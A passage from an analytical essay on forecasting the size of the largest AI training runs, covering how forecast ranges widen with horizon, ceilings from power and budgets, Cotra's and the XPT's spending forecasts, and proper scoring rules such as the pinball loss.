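to the variance, which grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. The five-year ratio rises only from 20 to 24, but the 25-year ratio goes from 26,000 to almost 5 million. Even a slow drift that a forecaster could hardly detect in ten years of data would dominate a forecast for the middle of the century.

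Growth can slow suddenly. If annual growth halves from 4.8-fold to 2.4-fold after the first year, the largest run will be 1.2 orders of magnitude smaller after five years than it would have been without the slowdown, and 7.2 orders smaller after 25. Giving this slowdown a 30 percent chance adds a third to the forecast's variance at five years and doubles it at 25.

A sudden change could also speed growth up. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported a survey on whether automated AI research could triple the growth rate of effective compute by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The median probability was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly, so a forecast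 of raw training compute needs a smaller allowance for a speedup than those percentages suggest.

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks in trend, and their forecasts still performed reasonably well. But those breaks were spread across many technologies, and the pooled errors describe an average case. A single series forecast over 25 years has only one outcome, which may be far from that average.

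### Doubt about the model and the starting point

Forecasters can also disagree about the form of growth. One may use a random walk, another a growth curve that levels off, and a third an economic model with feedback. When the models' probabilities are averaged, differences between their forecasts add to the spread. The models fit the same past data, so their forecasts start close together and move apart as the horizon lengthens.

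Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of the third kind. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more work. Automation raises economic output, part of which pays for more investment. This loop can accelerate growth, while the model's limits on energy and hardware efficiency can slow it. Users choose these settings, so each simulation shows what would follow from their assumptions. A forecaster still has to decide how probable those assumptions are.

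The random walk starts from the current record, which outsiders know only approximately, and this error also widens the range. If Epoch rates its estimate of the record "confident", the error band is a factor of 3 either way, which raises the one-year ratio from 3.1 to 4.3. If it rates the estimate "likely", the band is a factor of 10, which raises the ratio to 9. Unlike the other errors, this one doesn't grow with the horizon. After 25 years, even the factor of 10 would raise the ratio only from 26,000 to 31,000.

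### The current record as a floor

Because a record can't fall, the forecast needs a floor at the current value of *y*, which the formula doesn't impose. The floor matters mainly at short horizons, because expected growth increases in proportion to *h* while the accumulated shocks initially increase only with the square root of *h*. At 4.8-fold growth a year, the floor replaces the lowest 9 percent of the distribution six months ahead and the lowest 3 percent a year ahead, so it doesn't affect the quartiles at either horizon.

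The floor at today's record matters much more when growth is slow. If a forecaster expects the record to grow only 1.5-fold a year, 18 percent of the distribution is still below the current record after five years. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to a halt in growth, the lower quartile equals today's record at any horizon. The range can then widen only upward, because its lower end is fixed.

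### Ceilings

A firm ceiling has the opposite effect. Any percentile that would otherwise exceed the ceiling equals the ceiling instead. The range skews downward once the ceiling lowers the upper quartile, and it stops growing once the lower quartile also reaches the ceiling.

The result changes when the ceiling is uncertain, as real ceilings are. The first row of the table starts from Astra's 10^27 FLOP in autumn 2026 and runs the random walk to the end of 2030, with growth of 4.8-fold a year. The other rows add a ceiling based on Epoch's estimate of the largest run that electricity supplies would allow by 2030. They treat it first as a firm limit at the top of Epoch's 80 percent interval, then as a full distribution independent of the random walk.

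| | 25th percentile (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | 75th percentile (FLOP) | Interquartile ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.1 × 10^29 | 7.9 × 10^29 | 3.0 × 10^30 | 14.5 |
| Random walk with a firm ceiling of 2 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^29 | 7.9 × 10^29 | 2.0 × 10^30 | 9.7 |
| Power limit alone | 6.0 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^29 | 6.7 × 10^29 | 11.3 |
| Lower of the random walk and the power limit | 4.2 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3.5 × 10^29 | 8.2 |

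The last range is narrower than either of the two that produce it, because a very high outcome requires both fast growth and plentiful power. It is also nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The median changes more than the width, falling by more than a factor of six. If a boom in AI raised spending and power supply together, high outcomes would be more likely and the range would be closer to that of the power limit alone.

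Some ceilings apply to only one factor in the size of a run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with every chip in the world, a company in that position could outgrow the industry by at most a factor of 7 to 10. Astra's training cluster had about a seventh of OpenAI's computing power at that time, so using all of that power for one run would add another factor of about seven. Together these gains multiply to roughly 50- to 70-fold, or less than two orders of magnitude, and a developer can make each gain only once. Longer runs offer another limited gain.

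After that, the record can grow only as fast as the world's supply of computing power. This limit can slow the widening of the range, but the range still widens because the growth rate of that supply is also uncertain, and errors in forecasting it compound over time.

The size of the economy is a harder limit. If training compute grows 4.8-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold, spending has to grow about 3.6-fold. At that rate, OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion in 2026 would exceed the world's current annual output in about six years. The random walk doesn't include this limit. Its median for 2051 is about 10^44 FLOP, and even if chips improve steadily for 25 years, the hardware for such a run would cost roughly a billion times what the world now produces in a year.

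The interquartile ratio of 26,000 at 25 years therefore shows how widely the random variation seen in the past would, by itself, spread outcomes if nothing restrained growth. It is not a usable forecast. Over 25 years, which is about the horizon of the XPT's questions on 2050, a forecaster has to consider when growth will meet its limits and how high those limits will be by then.

The answers could still be many orders of magnitude apart, because AI might enlarge the economy that pays for it. When Metaculus asked about the largest run before a year of explosive economic growth, the lower quartile of forecasts was about 1/130 of the median, while the upper quartile was 200 million times the median. Only eight people made forecasts, but the direction of the skew makes sense because the largest run so far sets a minimum, and explosive growth removes the most obvious maximum.

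### The two open Metaculus dates

The Metaculus forecasts from January 2025 allow a rough test of the theory. The interquartile ratios are 45 and 142 for the two open dates. On a logarithmic scale, these are 1.66 and 2.15, so the later range is 1.3 times as wide.

The later date is probably the end of 2030, when Metaculus plans to settle the question for good. The nearer date is less certain, but January 2026 fits the spacing of the earlier dates. If both dates are right, the horizons in January 2025 were one and six years, and square-root growth predicts that the range widens by a factor of √6, or 2.4. If most of the forecasts were made when the question opened in January 2021, the horizons were five and ten years, and the predicted factor is √2, or 1.4. If the nearer date is January 2027 instead, the two predicted factors fall to 1.7 and 1.3.

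The forecast for January 2022 is a third data point. The next table uses that forecast's ratio of 4.8 as the one-year spread and applies square-root growth.

| Date forecast | Actual ratio | Predicted ratio if made in January 2021 | Predicted ratio if made in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (assumed) | 45 | 34 | 4.8 |
| End of 2030 | 142 | 146 | 48 |

The match with January 2021 is close, though partly by luck. The forecast for January 2022 was probably made late in the period when that question was open, with less than a year to go, in which case a forecast made a full year ahead would have had a wider range. The version of the formula with an estimated growth rate fits less well. With *m* = 10, it predicts that the later range will be 1.6 times as wide as the nearer one if the forecasts date from 2021, and 3 times as wide if they date from 2025.

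The clearest sign of old forecasts is the probability placed below the existing record. In January 2025, that record was Gemini Ultra's 580,000 petaFLOP/s-days, by Epoch's estimates. A bell curve fitted to the quartiles for the nearer date puts about 20 percent of the probability below that figure, even though such outcomes were no longer possible if the estimate was right. Forecasters who had recently reviewed their answers would have removed most of that probability.

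A constant source of uncertainty, such as measurement error, could also contribute, because it would make the two ranges more alike. To be the whole explanation, it would need a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude, which is more than even Epoch's "speculative" rating implies. Forecasters' expectations of a ceiling on training compute could have narrowed the later range, but they can't explain why the nearer range was so wide.

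Forecasters may also have had little reason to revise their ranges. The rules of Metaculus' AI tournament, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), required contestants to answer long-range questions to qualify for prizes, but their accuracy on those questions didn't affect their ranking. Metaculus wanted the answers to study how accuracy changes with the horizon. If contestants treated the later compute dates like those long-range questions, it made sense to enter a wide range once and leave it there.

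Old forecasts are therefore the most likely reason that the two ranges are so similar. The comparison only weakly supports the square-root rule, since it has three points, one uncertain date and forecasters who answered at different times. A better test would collect new forecasts for several dates from the same people on the same day.

### What a very wide range can tell a decision-maker

For some purposes, a forecast with an interquartile ratio of 20, let alone 26,000, is no more useful than saying that nobody knows. For example, even a ratio of 20 gives little help to an engineer who has to choose the capacity of a power line for one training site in 2031.

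But many decisions depend on whether or when the record will pass a certain level. Suppose a regulator wants a threshold above every existing model and considers 10^28 FLOP. If the record starts at 10^27 FLOP, then with growth of 4.8-fold a year and the same σ and *m*, the chance that it will have passed the threshold is 19 percent after one year, 75 percent after two and 93 percent after three. The top of the two-year range is more than 5 times the bottom, but the regulator can still tell that the threshold will probably need revision within two years. With growth of 3.6-fold a year, the chances would be 11, 58 and 83 percent, and the regulator's plan would be much the same.

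A clear trend can make an outcome unlikely even when the forecast range is wide. Solar panel costs had fallen about 10 percent a year, and Farmer and Lafond's forecast for the price in 2030, based on 33 years of data, had an interquartile ratio of about 4. Yet they put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at only about 5 percent. They also compared solar panels with an imaginary technology that cost a third as much and was not improving. The chance that solar was cheaper passed 50 percent after about 11 years, however much the competitor's price fluctuated. Larger fluctuations only made the probability change more gradually.

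The tails matter to anyone who has to prepare for an extreme outcome. A company or government might find expensive precautions worthwhile if a run 100 times the median has a 10 percent chance, but not if it has a 1 percent chance. The forecast is also least reliable in the tails, because ten yearly changes contain almost no information about events that happen once in a century. These probabilities therefore come mostly from the chosen curve and the forecaster's view of possible breaks in the trend.

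The rate of widening helps in choosing when to make a decision. In the example with σ = 0.35, a decision about 2031 has to allow for a ratio of 20 if it is made in 2026, but only 3 if it is made in 2030. Decision makers should therefore wait if they lose little by waiting, or revise their rules every year if they can. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, so their owners have to commit while the range is still wide, which makes flexible designs more valuable to them.

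In a 25-year forecast, even the median depends mostly on assumptions about how large training runs can get. A planner would do better to test a policy against several growth paths than to rely on any single percentile.

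## Forecasts that reach to 2050 and beyond

Forecasters who look as far as 2050 usually start from money. They can't count planned data centers that far ahead, and they can't simply extend the trend in compute, because long before 2050 the largest run would cost more than the world produces. But they can ask how much a company or government might pay for one. The size of the run then follows from

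compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar.

FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that a dollar's worth of computer time performs. It differs from FLOP/s per dollar, the speed of the hardware that a dollar buys outright.

Ajeya Cotra forecast spending this way in 2020, XPT participants did so in 2022, and Epoch AI chose spending inputs for its own model in 2023. Cotra's spending forecast for 2050 is about 1,700 times the XPT superforecasters' median.

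### Cotra's forecast of spending

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy. She estimated the compute this would take from biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, and separately forecast how much compute the largest training run could use in each year. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares her inputs with the XPT's and quotes her reasons.

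Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and gave $300 million as a conservative alternative. To reach $1 billion, the cost of the largest run would have to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with recent growth. She also thought companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced only promising research results.

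Cotra's forecast included runs that developers keep secret. She put AlphaStar's training compute at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and guessed that the largest unreleased or proprietary model had already used two to eight times as much, at a cost of $2 million to $8 million. Participants in the 2019 workshop had estimated AlphaStar's compute at 7 to 17 times Cotra's figure, so forecasters disagreed even about the starting point.

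For the years after 2025, she worked backward from what a company could afford in 2040 if it believed it could train a transformative model:

1. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion.
2. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.
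3. A company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040.
4. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run. That left about $100 billion for the run.

Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, while Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5 years for all years after 2025.

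Cotra also assumed that no run would cost more than 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy, which she expected to grow 3 percent a year. She based the cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's output over five years, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. The Apollo program cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years, or roughly 0.9 percent a year, which is slightly below her cap.

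US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, which makes the cap about $380 billion in 2040 and $510 billion in 2050. Spending that started at $1 billion in 2025 would reach the cap around 2042 if it doubled every two years, and around 2047 if it doubled every 2.5 years. With either doubling time, the cap determines Cotra's figure for 2050.

Hadshar, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, objects that several of these assumptions are upper bounds rather than middle estimates. Companies may not see a clear prospect of transformative AI, governments may never organize a national effort, and a single company could spend 1 percent of output only if wealth became very concentrated. Hadshar guessed that the largest run would cost $650 million in 2025 and that this cost would double every three years. It would still reach about $210 billion in 2050, a little less than half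 of Cotra's figure.

### Cotra's forecast of prices

Cotra based her price estimate on Nvidia's V100 chip, which rented for about $1 an hour. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and one-third utilization, an hour's rent buys

1.25 × 10^14 × 1/3 × 3,600 = 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. The largest run of that year would then use

$1 billion × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP,

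which is close to Epoch's later estimate for Grok 4.

In August 2022, Cotra lowered her estimate of the price of computing. The newer A100 chip gave two to three times as much computing per dollar as the V100, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and utilization had risen from a third to about a half. With the middle of each range, these corrections multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. Her new figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times the old one.

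In the same update, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely after a market downturn that had hit technology companies hard. That revision lowers the compute forecast, but the price revision raises it by much more. At the new price, 4 × 10^26 FLOP would cost only about $105 million.

In Cotra's model, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years from 2025 until a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP. She chose this rate as a compromise between a slow recent trend, in which the price halved about every 3.5 years, and a faster, much longer one that had continued through changes in the underlying technology. She also expected specialized chips to bring a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years, with a factor of three from spending less on moving data around and a factor of two from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. For later gains, she counted on unknown improvements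 and new kinds of hardware, such as optical computers.

Cotra warned readers not to rely much on these numbers. Of all the estimates in her report, she considered the hardware forecasts the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts. She found the price forecast most plausible until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that.

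The model nevertheless uses a single halving time. If the price halved every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, a dollar would buy 3.3 times less compute in 2040 and 7 times less in 2050. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for variables such as the price halving time, instead of distributions that change over time (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). Cotra gave a distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need, but only a single path, with no percentiles, for the size of the largest run.

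With Cotra's original 2025 price, that path leads to runs of about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2040 and 2 × 10^32 in 2050. Between 2025 and 2040, compute grows 1.8-fold a year, far slower than the 4.8-fold annual growth that Epoch measured among leading language models. Her forecast now looks high next to the XPT's, even though she assumed that growth would slow sharply after 2025.

### Question 46 of the XPT

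The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risks. In Question 46, participants forecast how much money would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each date, and the institute took the group's median for each percentile. Just over 30 superforecasters answered this question.

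The 2050 figures below are calculated from the 2024 figures and the doubling times that Hadshar reports. The median, for example, is $35 million × 2^(26/8.4), or about $300 million.

| Superforecasters | End of 2024 | Doubling time, 2024–2050 | End of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $10 million | 11.2 years | $50 million |
| Median | $35 million | 8.4 years | $300 million |
| 95th percentile | $70 million | 6.7 years | $1 billion |
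| 95th ÷ 5th | 7 | | about 20 |

The institute, not the forecasters, calculated the doubling times, which don't show that spending growth was expected to slow. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was $100 million, according to the discussion below Hadshar's post. Spending would therefore grow about 19 percent a year until 2030 and under 6 percent a year afterward. One commenter there used the 6.7-year doubling time to put the 95th percentile at $140 million in the early 2030s, then learned that the actual 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million.

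The forecast range widens very little between 2024 and 2050. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th rises from 7 to 20, and if errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interquartile ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.5. Under the square-root rule for accumulating shocks, a 95th-to-5th ratio of 7 at a horizon of about two years would grow to over 1,000 at 28 years.

A forecaster who was sure of a ceiling on spending could reasonably give such a narrow range, but the teams' written arguments describe many ways spending could take off. The range is narrow partly because the forecasts were pooled by taking the median of each percentile, which leaves out most of the disagreement between participants. One team reported a forecast of "astronomical" sums because AI might cause an economic explosion, but a single extreme forecast barely moves a median.

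### The arguments for low and high spending

Participants discussed the questions in teams, and each team summarized its members' arguments. According to one summary, forecasters disagreed because they used different methods. Those with low estimates multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Those with high estimates followed Cotra and expected spending to rise quickly toward limits set by commercial value, company budgets and the costs of past megaprojects.

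**Costs had been flat.** Several teams thought the largest runs had cost about $10 million for years. One team noted that the rapid trend from 2018 implied a run of $200 million to $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. This was good evidence against the 2018 trend but weaker evidence for a plateau, because it came from published models and the question also covered unreleased ones. Participants don't seem to have discussed unreleased models as a reason for higher forecasts. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is right, OpenAI had spent $50 million on it by August 2022, more than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024.

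**Budgets are limited.** One team calculated that if the 2018 trend continued, a run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies could pay. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. A budget limit rules out the 2018 trend, but it doesn't explain a 2050 median as low as $300 million. If spending started at $35 million in 2024 and doubled every year, it would reach $100 billion in 2036. A forecaster who expects much less than that by 2050 needs a reason why companies wouldn't want larger runs even if they could pay for them.

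DeepMind's Chinchilla research suggested that developers didn't have enough text to properly train models with more than about 100 billion parameters. One team concluded that models would become smaller and that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. But the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter also raised the compute needed to train a model of a given size. One participant accepted the text shortage but doubted it would last, because developers could use other data, such as video.

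Some teams expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of pretrained models to offset the growth in model size, so that costs would level off or fall after 2030. This forecast assumes developers want a fixed level of performance. If they are competing to have the best model, they may respond to a lower price by buying more compute.

**Single runs could become less important.** Companies might build AI from many separately trained modules, or keep improving one model for years instead of training new ones from scratch. Total spending could then be very large while the largest single run stayed small. This is the best argument for a low 2050 forecast, because it could happen even if companies stay interested in AI. It would also make the forecast hard to score, since people in 2050 may not agree on where one run ends and the next begins.

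Teams also suggested that recent spending had been partly for show, and that constraints on training time and data center size would limit the cost of a run.

However, forecasters expected companies to spend more as AI earned more. They cited competition between companies with "deep pockets" and rivalry between the United States and China. Some thought a government or an international group might launch a project like the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Europe. One team thought the chance of an eventual international collaboration was "not small".

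That possibility has become easier to specify since 2022. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a project in which the US government pools private companies' computing resources and spends as large a share of national output on compute as the Manhattan Project or Apollo program received at its peak. A US congressional commission has made such a program its top recommendation. The recommendation does not fund the program, but a megaproject on Cotra's scale would cost hundreds of times the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050. Anyone who gives it more than a 5 percent chance should put that percentile far above $1 billion.

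Some evidence for higher spending was already public. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute. OpenAI could divide that compute among many runs, but it was worth twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for spending on the largest single run of 2030. Another commenter replied that participants made these forecasts before ChatGPT and before anyone had published much about GPT-4.

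### How the experts' forecasts changed

The experts' initial forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. During the tournament, the experts lowered their forecasts considerably, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. At the end, the experts' median for 2024 was $60 million, compared with the superforecasters' $35 million.

The tournament's organizers rewarded convincing explanations as well as accurate forecasts, which encouraged participants to persuade one another. If the experts changed their forecasts because they had learned something, their final forecasts should be better than their first ones. If they instead deferred to the superforecasters' reputation for accuracy, the group lost information, and the two sets of final forecasts look more independent than they are. It isn't clear from the summaries which happened. The experts moved much further than the superforecasters,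 which could reflect deference or better arguments from the superforecasters.

Later evidence suggests the experts may have conceded too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave it 24.6 percent. The questions were about AI's capabilities rather than its cost, but the results cast doubt on deferring to superforecasters about AI.

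Only five to seven AI specialists answered the questions that Hadshar compared with the models, so the expert figures also include people who study existential risk in general, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. There were 14 to 21 of them, depending on the question.

### Epoch's spending inputs

In May 2023, Epoch released its Direct Approach. Like Cotra's model, it estimates when transformative AI will arrive, but it uses measured relationships between compute and performance instead of biological comparisons. Epoch assumed that the largest run of 2023 would cost $61 million, based on a tentative estimate that GPT-4 had cost $43 million in 2022. It assumed spending would then grow 34 to 91 percent a year (80 percent interval).

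Epoch intended these inputs to show what past trends would imply, not what its staff believed. Even so, the range is lower than the long-run trend that Hadshar quotes from the same line of research. Between 2009 and 2022, the cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly tripled annually.

Hadshar sets the growth rates side by side. The last column converts them to doubling times.

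| Source | Growth in spending per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 80% interval | 34–91% | 1.1–2.4 years |
| XPT experts, 5th and 95th percentiles | 5.7–19.5% | 3.9–12.5 years |
| XPT superforecasters, 5th and 95th percentiles | 6.4–11% | 6.7–11.2 years |

Cotra's doubling time of two to two and a half years corresponds to growth of 32 to 41 percent a year, near the bottom of Epoch's range. Neither XPT range overlaps with Epoch's, even though the XPT ranges are meant to cover 90 percent of the probability and Epoch's only 80 percent.

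The comparison somewhat overstates the disagreement. The superforecasters' 6.4 and 11 percent are the growth rates of their 5th and 95th percentiles between 2024 and 2050, not percentiles of the growth rate. Growth from the 2024 median of $35 million to the 5th and 95th percentiles for 2050 would be about 1 and 14 percent a year, respectively. The XPT rates are also averages over 26 years, including the expected slowdown. Growth from the 2024 median to the 95th percentile for 2030 is 39 percent a year, just inside Epoch's range.

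The forecasts still differ on cost. Seven years of growth at Epoch's rates would bring the cost of the largest training run in 2030 to between $470 million and $5.7 billion. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for that year is $250 million, about half the low end of that range.

At Epoch's growth rate of 34 percent a year, the largest training run would cost about $165 billion by 2050, which is below Cotra's cap. At Epoch's rate of 91 percent, it would cost $2.5 quadrillion, more than 20 times the world's current annual output. A forecaster who uses the Direct Approach range for 2050 therefore needs a ceiling, and the upper part of the forecast depends on that ceiling rather than on the growth rate.

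More recent projections are even further from the XPT's. Epoch AI now expects the largest models of 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A single run would account for only part of that, because a company can use the same hardware for years. If a $200 billion cluster lasts four years and a run occupies it for 100 days, the run's share of the hardware cost is about $14 billion, which is still 140 times the superforecasters' median for 2030.

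### From dollars to FLOP

XPT participants also forecast the price of computing in question 47. Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, with the price halving every 4.1 years until 2050. Multiplying the FLOP per dollar by their spending forecasts gives a rough forecast of the largest run's size.

| | Spending in 2050 | FLOP per dollar in 2050 | Largest run in 2050 (FLOP) |
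|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | $300 million | 5.7 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| Cotra, 2020 inputs | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^32 |
| Cotra, 2022 price | $510 billion | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^33 |

The superforecasters' 2050 figure is less than 20 times the compute that GPT-6 Astra used in 2026. Cotra's original figure is about 12,000 times theirs. Spending accounts for a factor of 1,700 and prices for a factor of 7, so on a logarithmic scale about four-fifths of the gap comes from spending.

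The two price forecasts also measure different things. The XPT question specified a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's revised price allowed for the discounts that large companies get. She also included savings specific to AI, such as lower precision, which weren't relevant to the XPT question. One XPT team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used an outdated Wikipedia table, which led them to predict future prices worse than manufacturers had already achieved. The XPT price forecast therefore deserves even less weight than its 26-year horizon alone would suggest.

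### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

In the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050 spending on the largest run is 20 times their 5th, or a factor of about five either way. Cotra's figure is 1,700 times the superforecasters' median, so the XPT range alone understates how much well-informed people disagree.

One way to include this disagreement is to average the probabilities from the two forecasts. Cotra gave no range for spending, so the table below assumes her forecast has the same spread as the superforecasters', centered on $510 billion.

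| Weight on Cotra's forecast | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Interquartile ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $190 million | $400 million | $1.2 billion | 6.4 |
| 50% | $300 million | $12 billion | $510 billion | 1,700 |
| 80% | $120 billion | $380 billion | $800 billion | 6.4 |

With equal weights, each quartile is the median of one of the original forecasts, and the combined median of $12 billion is unlikely under either forecast. With a weight of 20 or 80 percent, both quartiles fall within the more heavily weighted forecast, and the interquartile ratio drops to 6.4 even though a one-in-five chance of a completely different outcome remains. The outer percentiles are more informative here. With a 20 percent weight on Cotra, the 95th percentile is about $950 billion, compared with the superforecasters' $1 billion.

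The choice of weights depends largely on how valuable AI becomes. Cotra's figure for 2040 assumes that a company sees a chance to train a transformative model and spends accordingly. XPT participants had to allow for the possibility that no such chance would appear, and the superforecasters thought one probably would not appear. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75 percent that world output would grow more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. If they had shared Cotra's expectations of AI, they would probably have forecast higher spending.

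Using one group's spending forecast in another group's model can combine inconsistent assumptions. Cotra's model, with her own inputs, gives a 46 percent chance that someone could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050. Hadshar finds that the chance falls to about 20 percent with the superforecasters' median inputs. In the Direct Approach, the superforecasters' inputs move the median arrival date of transformative AI from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs move it to 2052. Slower growth in spending is the largest cause of the difference in both models. But these calculations take spending from a world where people expect little from AI and put it in a model where AI becomes extremely valuable.

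Disagreement can also overstate uncertainty. If one group relied on outdated prices and missed unreleased models, a well-informed forecaster should give its forecast less weight instead of treating the whole gap between the groups as real doubt about the future. Forecasters who borrow from each other can also agree closely and still be wrong. Some of the high estimates in the XPT used Cotra's reasoning, so they did not independently support her forecast.

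## Rules for scoring a percentile forecast

The simplest check on a forecast, whether the outcome fell between its quartiles, is too easy to pass. A forecaster can pass every time by giving a lower quartile of 1 FLOP and an upper quartile of 10^100 FLOP, but that range is too wide to be useful for predicting the size of the largest training run.

Checking many forecasts together helps a little, because only half of all outcomes should fall between the quartiles. But a forecaster could pass this check with useless ranges, by making half of them so wide that they are almost certain to contain the outcome and the rest so narrow that they are almost certain to miss it.

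Less obvious methods can fail in the same way. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated a series whose volatility changes from step to step and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods. Each forecast was an interval meant to have a 95 percent chance of containing the next value. The last column shows the interval score (defined below), which penalizes both width and misses, so lower is better.

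| Method | Outcomes inside | Average width | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The share of outcomes inside the interval can't distinguish the three methods. Ranking them by average width doesn't work either, because the third method has the narrowest intervals on average but isn't the best. It achieves a low average width by shrinking its interval to a single point when the series is most volatile, which is when a user most needs a range.

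### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If lower scores are better, *Q* is the forecaster's true belief and *P* is any other forecast, then

expected score of *Q* ≤ expected score of *P*,

where the forecaster works out both expectations using *Q*. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Some rules count upward, like prizes, and others count downward, like fines. The definition is the same with the inequality reversed.

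Many natural rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose people forecast whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17 percent and scores 0.72 on average. A forecaster who says 5 percent scores 0.95 on five rolls out of six and 0.05 on the other, for an average of 0.80.

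Gneiting and Raftery found the same effect in about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model, and typical errors were 1.55 times as large as expected from the spread among the runs. Under four proper rules, the best scores came from multiplying the spread by 1.6 to 2.4. Under an improper rule that scores a forecast by the height of its probability curve at the outcome, the best score came from shrinking the spread to a twentieth of its size, which would have made the forecasts far more overconfident.

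### The pinball loss

The pinball loss is the usual proper rule for a single percentile. Let *p* be the percentile's level (0.25 for the lower quartile), *q* the forecaster's value for it, and *y* the outcome. Then

loss = *p* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*,

loss = (1 − *p*) × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below *q*.

For the median, the penalty for a miss of a given size is the same in either direction. For the lower quartile, the penalty per unit of error is 0.75 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0.25 if it is above. This three-to-one ratio matches the odds, since the outcome should be above the lower quartile three times out of four.

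To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster considers raising *q* by a small amount *d*. Let *F* be the probability, in the forecaster's own view, that the outcome will be below *q*. With probability *F* the change adds (1 − *p*) × *d* to the loss, and with probability 1 − *F* it saves *p* × *d*. The expected change is

*F* × (1 − *p*) × *d* − (1 − *F*) × *p* × *d* = (*F* − *p*) × *d*.

Raising *q* lowers the expected loss if *F* is less than *p*, and lowering *q* does so if *F* is more than *p*. The expected loss is therefore lowest when *F* equals *p*, which is when *q* matches the forecaster's own belief about the percentile.

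The score for a forecast of several percentiles is the sum of the losses on the individual percentiles. An infinitely wide range no longer gets the best score, because each extra order of magnitude between a quartile and the outcome adds 0.25 to the total loss.

### Scoring the Metaculus range

One example is the nearer of the two dates that Metaculus has not yet settled for the 2021 compute question. If that date is January 2026, the best available substitute for an official outcome is Epoch's estimate that Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

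The base-10 logarithm of that outcome is 26.70. The quartiles and median come from the forecast as it stood in January 2025.

| Percentile | Forecast (FLOP) | Logarithm | Distance from outcome | Cost per unit | Loss |
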